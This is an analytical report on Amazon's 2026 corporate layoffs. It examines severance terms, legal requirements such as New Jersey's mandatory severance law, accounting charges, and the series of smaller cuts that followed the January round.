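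Confino reports that in 2022 employees' restricted stock units continued to vest "during that time period". This could mean the weeks that severance covered, or just the paid notice period before them. The difference would matter in the January round, because many employees left on 28 April and had shares due in May. If vesting continued for the severance weeks, even someone with two years' service would have received any shares due by 26 May. There is no evidence that the January package included vesting during those weeks.

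Meta and the payments company Block were more generous to new employees than Amazon was. According to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*, Meta offered 16 weeks of severance pay plus two for each year of service in 2025, and Block offered 20 weeks plus one for each year in a more recent round of layoffs.

| | Two years' service | Ten years' service |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, likely severance | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
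| Amazon, with the 90 days' pay | About 17 weeks | About 33 weeks |
| Meta, 2025 | 20 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Block | 22 weeks | 30 weeks |

Amazon's terms look meagre if only severance is compared, but fairly ordinary if the 90 days of pay are included. The second comparison is the most favourable to Amazon, because Meta and Block may also have paid people during a notice period.

### Who could get severance?

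Galetti offered severance even to employees who chose not to look for another job at Amazon. Anyone who accepted an internal transfer stayed employed and so presumably got none. Cup of Code's *Layoffs 2026*, a blog post by an employee in Ireland who was laid off in the October round, says that people who move internally "usually forfeit" their severance. The blogger had worked at Amazon for six years and did not want to risk "down-payment-sized" money by staying.

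An American employee with ten years' service would have gained financially from turning down a transfer only if they found an equally well-paid job within about 20 weeks of leaving, by mid-September. One with two years' service would have had to find such a job by late May. Short-serving employees therefore had little financial reason to prefer severance to a transfer, though this calculation ignores shares and health insurance.

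Finding work at another company does not seem to have cancelled the severance. The American Bazaar quotes a Reddit user who said they were laid off in January and quickly found a remote job, so "essentially my entire severance is going straight into the bank". The user did not give an amount.

Resigning before the separation date was riskier, because severance normally goes to people whose employer ends their job. An employee with ten years' service who left for a competitor on 31 March could have lost the whole $69,200 and their last four weeks of pay.

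Amazon may also have had other eligibility rules. In its Virginia letter about the grocery store closures, Amazon promised "eligible affected employees" information about severance "(as applicable)". The store workers were not part of the January round, but Business Insider's *Amazon is laying off thousands of workers as it closes Fresh stores* reports that Amazon offered them severance too.

#### Did employees have to give up the right to sue?

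Amazon probably required a release, a signed agreement not to bring legal claims over the job or the layoff. Employers commonly ask for one in exchange for severance they don't legally have to pay. Twitter did so in 2022, according to Confino. The phrase "severance package offer" in Galetti's email fits this practice, because an employee can accept or refuse an offer.

After the October round, the Beverly Hills Bar Association's *What Amazon Employees Need to Know About Disability Benefits* urged employees to have a lawyer review the agreement before signing, and suggested asking to exclude disability claims from "any waiver". This wording suggests that the author expected a release, but doesn't prove Amazon's agreement contained one.

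If Amazon wanted a release that covered age discrimination, federal law required it to give employees aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider the agreement and seven days to change their minds after signing. It also had to give them the job titles and ages of the people it had selected for layoff in their part of the company, and the ages of people in the same jobs whom it had not selected. These lists would be much better evidence of who lost their jobs than WARN notices, but employers do not have to publish them.

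### How long did health cover last?

Employees kept their normal health benefits until their separation date. The benefits Amazon paid for after that are less clear, because they seem to have changed between 2022 and 2026.

Under a federal law known as COBRA, people who leave a job can usually stay on their employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium, including the part their employer used to pay. In 2022 Amazon gave employees $297 towards COBRA for each week of severance, according to Confino. That would be $1,188 for someone with two years' service and $5,940 for someone with ten. Employees who took the voluntary buyout got a weekly stipend for 12 weeks instead.

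The Reddit user from the May 2026 layoffs said Amazon offered six months of insurance premiums, apparently regardless of length of service. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed only that the company was offering "transitional health care" in that round, without saying for how long. If the January terms were the same, someone who left on 28 April would have had Amazon's help with premiums until about the end of October.

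The change would have helped newer employees most. If a family's plan cost $2,000 a month, for example, six months of premiums would be worth $12,000. That is almost as much as the severance pay of someone with two years' service and a $180,000 salary, and about ten times what that employee would have received towards COBRA under the 2022 terms.

### What did the law guarantee?

Federal law requires notice of a mass layoff but not severance. Jackson Lewis' *Comparison of WARN and New Jersey Plant Closing/Mass Layoff Law* lists the federal severance requirement as "N/A". So in most of the United States, Amazon could decide how much severance to offer and what to ask for in return, unless an employee's contract specified otherwise.

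New Jersey is an important exception. Since 2023, employers there have had to give 90 days' notice of a covered layoff and pay severance of one week's pay for each full year of service. Wages paid during the notice period don't count toward this severance. Severance was previously a penalty for giving too little notice, but the National Law Review explains that employers now owe it even when they give enough notice. If the notice is too short, they owe each affected employee another four weeks' pay.

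The law very probably applied to Amazon's corporate employees in the state. It covers layoffs of 50 or more people anywhere in New Jersey, and can include people who work elsewhere but report to a New Jersey site, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey's Mini-WARN Act Amendments, Including Mandatory Severance, Now in Effect*. Amazon's notice included roughly 73 people who were probably corporate staff, which should have been enough to trigger the law even without the supermarket closures.

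An employer also can't make people sign a release to get the legal minimum. If Amazon wanted a release from its New Jersey staff, it had to offer something extra. The table assumes that Amazon used its likely formula and that its own severance counted towards the state minimum.

| Length of service | New Jersey minimum, without a release | Amazon's likely offer | Extra for signing |
|---|---|---|---|
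| 2 years | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 years | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20 years | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | None |
| 25 years | 25 weeks | 20 weeks | None |

On a $180,000 salary, a New Jersey employee with ten years' service who refused to sign would still have received about $34,600, while a colleague in Seattle who did the same might have received nothing. For New Jersey employees with more than 20 years' service, Amazon would have had to exceed its usual cap to comply with state law. Few employees had worked there that long, but those who had would have had no financial reason to sign unless Amazon offered something else.

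The penalty also gave Amazon a strong reason to give enough notice in New Jersey, where its 90-day period left no days to spare. If the notice had been too short, Amazon would have owed an employee with two years' service six weeks' pay instead of two.

Older guides to the New Jersey law can be misleading. Epstein Becker Green's *Major Revisions to New Jersey's WARN Act Require Payment of Severance* says that the minimum covers both part-time and full-time employees, but gives a start date of July 2020, which the state later postponed. The Jackson Lewis chart describes New Jersey severance only as a penalty for short notice, which is no longer correct.

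Outside states with such laws, an employee who thought the January severance was too low would have had a weak legal case without a contract, a written severance plan or evidence of discrimination, because Amazon had not publicly promised an amount. Signing a release would usually have weakened the case further.

### What do Amazon's severance charges show?

Amazon reported $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs for the third quarter of 2025, "primarily related to planned role eliminations", and another $730 million for the fourth quarter. Amazon's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) puts the total for the year at about $2.7 billion, so about $170 million must have come from the first half of the year, before the October round.

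| Severance charge | Amount | Roles cut | Average per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.8 billion | 14,000 (October round) | $129,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $730 million | 16,000 (January round) | $46,000 |
| Both quarters | $2.53 billion | 30,000 (both rounds) | $84,000 |

The first two averages are probably wrong because they are based on the assumption that each quarter's charge covered one round. Amazon offered similar support in both rounds, so an October job cut is unlikely to have cost almost three times as much as a January one.

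A better explanation is that Amazon recorded part of the January round's cost in the third quarter. That quarter ended on 30 September, four weeks before Amazon announced the October cuts, but companies can record severance before announcing a layoff if they think they will probably have to pay it and can estimate the amount. If the third-quarter charge included January's cuts, that would be further evidence that Amazon had planned about 30,000 cuts from the start. Amazon may also have recorded some of January's costs in 2026, which would make the fourth-quarter figure look too low.

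The combined average of $84,000 is more useful, but it is still too high to be a typical severance payment. Under the likely formula, someone earning $180,000 would get at most $69,200. The charge probably also includes some or all of the pay for the 90 days when employees were not working, which comes to about $44,400 on that salary. Subtracting the full $44,400 leaves about $40,000, or 11 to 12 weeks of severance, which the formula would give for nearly six years' service. That is a believable average for Amazon's corporate staff, but the calculation assumes a salary and ignores the cost of health insurance and outplacement.

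The charges may also cover people outside the two rounds. According to the annual report, the charges affected every segment of the company, and Amazon recorded part of them under "Fulfillment", which includes the cost of staffing warehouses, physical shops and customer service centres. Some of the fourth-quarter charge could therefore be for the grocery store closures, especially because Amazon wrote down the value of physical shops in the same quarter. If the two charges also covered all of the roughly 8,200 to 10,600 shop workers, the average per person would fall to between $62,000 and $66,000.

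Even an accurate average would hide large differences between employees. Someone with ten years' service would get five times as much severance as someone with two years' service on the same salary, and people who transferred would get none. A relatively small number of long-serving, highly paid managers could raise the average well above what most people received. Severance abroad follows local law and agreements with staff, which can be more generous than the American terms.

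Fortune's *Layoffs cost companies billions* (2023) made the same calculation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It found averages of $80,000 at Microsoft, about $89,000 at Meta and between $158,000 and $192,000 at Alphabet. Amazon's $84,000 is close to the Microsoft and Meta figures, although prices and salaries had risen since then. The comparison is approximate because companies count different things as severance costs, and Meta's figure also covers other personnel costs.

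## Did broad layoffs continue after Amazon said that was "not our plan"?

Amazon kept cutting corporate jobs after January 2026, but in much smaller numbers. It confirmed cuts in particular units six times between March and the start of December, and the two largest each affected fewer than 1,000 people. Galetti's statement that broad cuts every few months were "not our plan" therefore held at least until early December, but it applied only to broad cuts and did not mean that the layoffs were nearly over.

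### What did Galetti rule out?

In the January memo on Amazon's website, Galetti wrote that some employees might wonder whether the layoffs were "the beginning of a new rhythm", in which Amazon would "announce broad reductions every few months". She answered, "That's not our plan", but added that "just as we always have", every team would keep evaluating its "ownership, speed, and capacity to invent for customers" and "make adjustments as appropriate".

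Galetti's denial was heavily qualified. She put no number on "broad", but she was writing about rounds of 14,000 and 16,000 jobs that reached most of the company's large units. By that standard, a few hundred jobs in one unit is not broad. "Every few months" describes a repeating pattern, so a single large round in November would have embarrassed Amazon but not quite established that pattern. "Not our plan" also left room for plans to change. If sales had collapsed over the summer and Amazon had cut another 15,000 jobs, Galetti could truthfully have said that nobody had planned this in January.

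Another company-wide round of many thousands of layoffs in the spring or summer would have contradicted her most clearly, especially if it emerged that Amazon was already preparing it in January. A series of small cuts that added up to a similar total would also have contradicted her in substance, whatever Amazon called them. But her sentence about "adjustments" allows for occasional cuts to single teams.

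Departures in April on notices given in January would not count as new layoffs, though they caused some confusion at the time. TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) reported on 29 April that layoffs were hitting workers across several states, but it was describing the separation date of cuts Amazon had announced three months earlier.

Some reporters took the sentence about adjustments as a warning. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*, wrote that Amazon had hinted in January that layoffs would continue. That reading is fair and doesn't conflict with the denial, since Galetti was denying a plan for broad layoffs, while the sentence about adjustments referred to smaller ones.

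Her claim that Amazon had "always" made such adjustments is true of the previous two years. Chain Store Age lists hundreds of job cuts in AWS in April 2024 and about 200 in the North America stores group in January 2025. AWS cut at least hundreds more jobs in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes piecemeal cuts over the same period in books, devices and the Wondery podcast business. But "always" overstates the pattern, because most of Amazon's businesses had spent several years adding staff before late 2022.

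### What had Amazon said after earlier cuts?

Employees had some reason to be wary of the phrase "make adjustments as appropriate", which is no more specific than the wording Amazon used in October 2025. In that month's memo, also on Amazon's website, Galetti wrote that in 2026 the company expected to keep hiring in some areas while "finding additional places we can remove layers". That sounds routine, but 16,000 job cuts followed three months later.

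The October sentence also covered all of 2026, and Galetti did not withdraw it in January. Employees who read both memos could expect more cuts during the year but no more rounds as large as the last two, which is roughly what happened.

The other precedent is from March 2023, when Jassy announced about 9,000 job cuts two months after announcing 18,000. In a message on Amazon's website, he explained that the company had not announced them all at once because some teams were still working on their reviews in late 2022, and he preferred to share decisions as Amazon made them instead of rushing the rest. Galetti gave almost the same explanation for the January 2026 round.

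After its second large cut, in March 2023, Amazon made only piecemeal cuts for two and a half years, until October 2025. If the same pattern held, the January 2026 round, also the second large cut, would be the last for a while. But this is only one precedent, and it can't show whether Amazon keeps promises about future rounds, because Jassy made none in 2023.

In January 2026, most affected AWS employees got their notice on the day Amazon announced the layoffs. In that respect, Amazon treated its staff better than it had during the earlier round of 9,000 cuts. Jassy announced those cuts before the teams had decided which jobs would go, and he expected those decisions by mid to late April. Most of the cuts were to fall in AWS, human resources, advertising and the video streaming service Twitch, so employees there had to wait weeks to learn whether they would lose their jobs.

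### Which corporate jobs did Amazon cut after January?

| Date in 2026 | Where | Jobs cut | Amazon's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Robotics | At least 100 | A regular review of how it organises its teams |
| Mid-May | Selling Partner Services | "A relatively small number" | A regular review, as in March |
| May and early June | Several businesses in Washington State | 57 | Small organisational changes, mostly affecting fewer than five people per business |
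| 22 July | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Not disclosed | "Sharpening our focus" on what matters most to customers |
| 7 October | Mainly Stores | Fewer than 1,000 | A structure that helps it "deliver on our priorities" |
| 28 October | Devices and services | No more than 250 | Efficiency and a better fit with its product plans |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Fewer than 1,000 | Nearly the same words as on 7 October |

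Amazon also filed layoff notices in Washington for 121 workers in August and about 95 in November. The table excludes both notices because the August one includes warehouse staff and the November one could overlap with the October cuts.

The list is probably incomplete, because Amazon does not usually announce cuts of this size. It published Galetti's memos itself, but it generally confirmed the later cuts after reporters had heard about them from staff. The 57 job cuts in May and June became public only through a WARN notice, which GeekWire reported. Those affected included 16 software engineers and some directors and senior managers. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the company had filed the notice because several businesses had each made small changes. Even under Washington's strict law, 40 scattered layoffs in a month could go unnoticed.

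#### March to July

The robotics unit designs machines for Amazon's warehouses. Bensinger's figure of at least 100 white-collar jobs came from two people familiar with the matter. Some of the cuts may be explained by Amazon's decision in January to stop developing Blue Jay, a robot with several arms that it had unveiled only the previous October. Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge, told staff that the decision was "difficult but necessary" and that robotics was still a "strategic priority", according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Lays Off Nearly 100 Employees in Robotics Division as Restructuring Continues*. Galetti had promised in January to keep investing in "strategic areas", but working in one evidently did not protect employees from layoffs.

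Selling Partner Services helps other companies sell through Amazon's website, from signing them up to managing their accounts. Amazon gave no exact figure for the May cuts, according to *Amazon cuts jobs in Selling Partner Services division* (Vimal, 2026).

The July cuts were in Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, which builds its large AI models. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could understand and learn as well as a person can. The cuts reportedly affected teams that adapt models for particular uses and teams that do post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text (Free Press Journal, *Amazon Lays Off Employees In AGI Division Even As AI Spending Surges*). Amazon told Millward that building such models was still among its most important work (*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026). It did not say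 how many people were leaving or, according to KIRO 7 News' *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026), where they worked.

#### October to December

The Stores cuts came during Prime Big Deal Days, one of Amazon's biggest sales. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, names customer service, selling partner support and retail engineering among the teams affected. People in the United States, India and Britain lost their jobs.

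The figure of "fewer than 1,000" came from one person who spoke to Reuters, and it is an upper limit, so Bishop's "hundreds" is safer. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) made the figure sound slightly larger in its headline, and a Reuters story three weeks later said "about 1,000".

That later Reuters story, Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), reported the cuts in devices and services, which mostly affected software developers. They came exactly a year after Amazon announced the October round. The same day, the company introduced a new alarm clock and photo frame that use Alexa.

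The size of the December cuts is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) notes that Reuters put them at fewer than 1,000 and GeekWire at a few hundred. GeekWire placed them in the Stores and PXT organisations.

Amazon's explanations changed after January. In statements to reporters about these cuts, it cited priorities, focus and regular reviews, and no longer mentioned layers and bureaucracy. In October and December it said it had "adjusted" parts of its business, which is close to Galetti's "make adjustments as appropriate". This may just be how Amazon's press office writes, but it fits her distinction between broad and ordinary reductions.

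### Were any of the later cuts broad?

Each of these cuts was much smaller than the January round. The highest published figures for the cuts in the table, plus the August and November filings, add up to about 2,600 jobs over ten months, or 16% of the January round.

This total leaves out the layoffs in Selling Partner Services in May and the AGI group in July, for which Amazon gave no numbers. If each group had lost 1,000 people, which is probably far too many to call a "relatively small number", the total would be about 4,600, still less than a third of the January round. The real number could easily be lower, because the 2,600 counts both "fewer than 1,000" figures as a full 1,000.

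The Washington filings allow a check that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The three later notices cover 273 people, compared with 2,198 in January. If Washington's share of the later cuts was the same as its share of the January round, the later cuts would total about 2,000 worldwide. This estimate is rough because the notices include some warehouse workers and probably leave out the December cuts, but a hidden round of 10,000 jobs would be hard to reconcile with it.

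The three cuts Amazon made between 7 October and 1 December come closest to a broad layoff. They affected retail, devices and human resources, among other areas, and the Stores cuts alone reached three countries. Employees could reasonably see them as one reduction in three parts. But together they totaled at most 2,250 jobs, about a seventh of the January round, and nobody has reported a common plan behind them like the one that linked the October 2025 and January 2026 layoffs.

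Much of the press described the later cuts similarly. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) called the October cuts "the latest in a series of small reductions" since the 30,000 job cuts. The News International's *Amazon lays off employees in artificial general intelligence division* (2026) had used much the same description in July, and the summary of Betz's article on the December cuts called them "targeted". On the day Amazon announced the January layoffs, Hallam described them as completing the downsizing that began in 2025.

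Amazon was also hiring. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said it planned to take on 11,000 software developers, interns and engineers in 2026, according to The Deep Dive's *Amazon Cuts More Jobs in Seller Services as Tech Layoffs Surpass 45,000*. Because that number includes interns, who normally stay for only a few months, it doesn't show how many lasting jobs Amazon planned to fill. Still, the plan suggests Amazon was moving jobs around as well as cutting them.

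### Did employees feel any more secure?

Galetti denied that there would be a "new rhythm" of broad cuts, but small cuts came somewhat regularly. From 28 January to 1 December, Amazon confirmed a new cut about every seven weeks on average, and the longest gap, from July to October, was 11 weeks.

Some teams had repeated cuts. After the October 2025 and January 2026 rounds, Selling Partner Services had cuts in May and again in October 2026. Human resources had large cuts in October 2025, probably more in January 2026, and another round in December.

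Workers affected by the smaller cuts were also treated much like those in the larger ones. Workers in the devices unit got text messages and emails early on a Wednesday morning, which Tuoi Tre News calls the company's custom. Amazon offered US employees in the AGI group 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding work elsewhere, transitional health benefits and possible severance, roughly what it had offered in January.

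The average corporate employee was several times less likely to be laid off after January, though. Amazon laid off about 4.6% of its corporate staff in the January round and, on the published figures, fewer than 1% over the rest of the year. Employees could rarely know which team would be next, and the lower average risk was little comfort to those whose teams had already lost people twice.

In April, a rumour spread that Amazon would cut another 14,000 jobs in May and might close whole teams in China. It began with a post on Blind, a forum where employees write anonymously, and Lei Feng, a Chinese technology site, repeated it. Amazon called the reports "false and not based in fact", according to The American Bazaar.

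Amazon's denial was accurate. The only known corporate cuts in May were those in Selling Partner Services and the scattered ones in Washington. The rumour was easy to believe because a leak about 30,000 job cuts had recently turned out to be true. Amazon's flat denial was a useful clue that this rumour was different, because the company had declined to comment when Reuters asked about the January round before it happened.

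Some employees may not have been reassured. HRKatha, an Indian HR news site, reported that some were frustrated by unclear performance criteria, and LatestLY described a "sense of uncertainty" on internal and professional forums. Both reports rely on unnamed workers' comments about a rumour, so they are weak evidence of the mood among more than 300,000 people. They also date from April, before most of the smaller cuts, so they reflect the shock of the two large rounds more than what followed.

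The accounts of overwork have a similar problem. The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, describes rising workloads and worsening work-life balance among the people who stayed. Most of that probably comes from losing 30,000 colleagues, not from the few thousand later cuts. It also quotes an AWS engineer who called being laid off in January a blessing in disguise, because of the return-to-office rules and the pressure to use AI.

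The evidence for continued insecurity is mostly circumstantial but persuasive. Even without a 16,000-person round, people will worry about their jobs if some team loses staff every couple of months. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) treated the December cuts as part of an ongoing restructuring, and many employees would probably have agreed. Galetti's statement was accurate about the size of later cuts, but it was little help to an employee deciding whether it was safe to take out a mortgage.

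### Could another broad round still come?

Amazon's large rounds of layoffs since 2022 all came between October and March. In his 2023 message, Jassy tied large cuts to annual planning, when teams decide how to use money and staff. The second phase of that year's planning ended in March. A spring and summer without a large round is therefore weaker evidence that broad layoffs stopped than it may seem, because Amazon would have been unlikely to announce one then anyway.

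By early December 2026, about two months into the next such season, Amazon had cut at most 2,250 jobs that season, compared with 14,000 by the same point a year earlier. That is a good sign for its staff, but both previous seasons included a large cut in January. If Amazon made another in January 2027, a year after the last, it could still argue that once a year is not "every few months".
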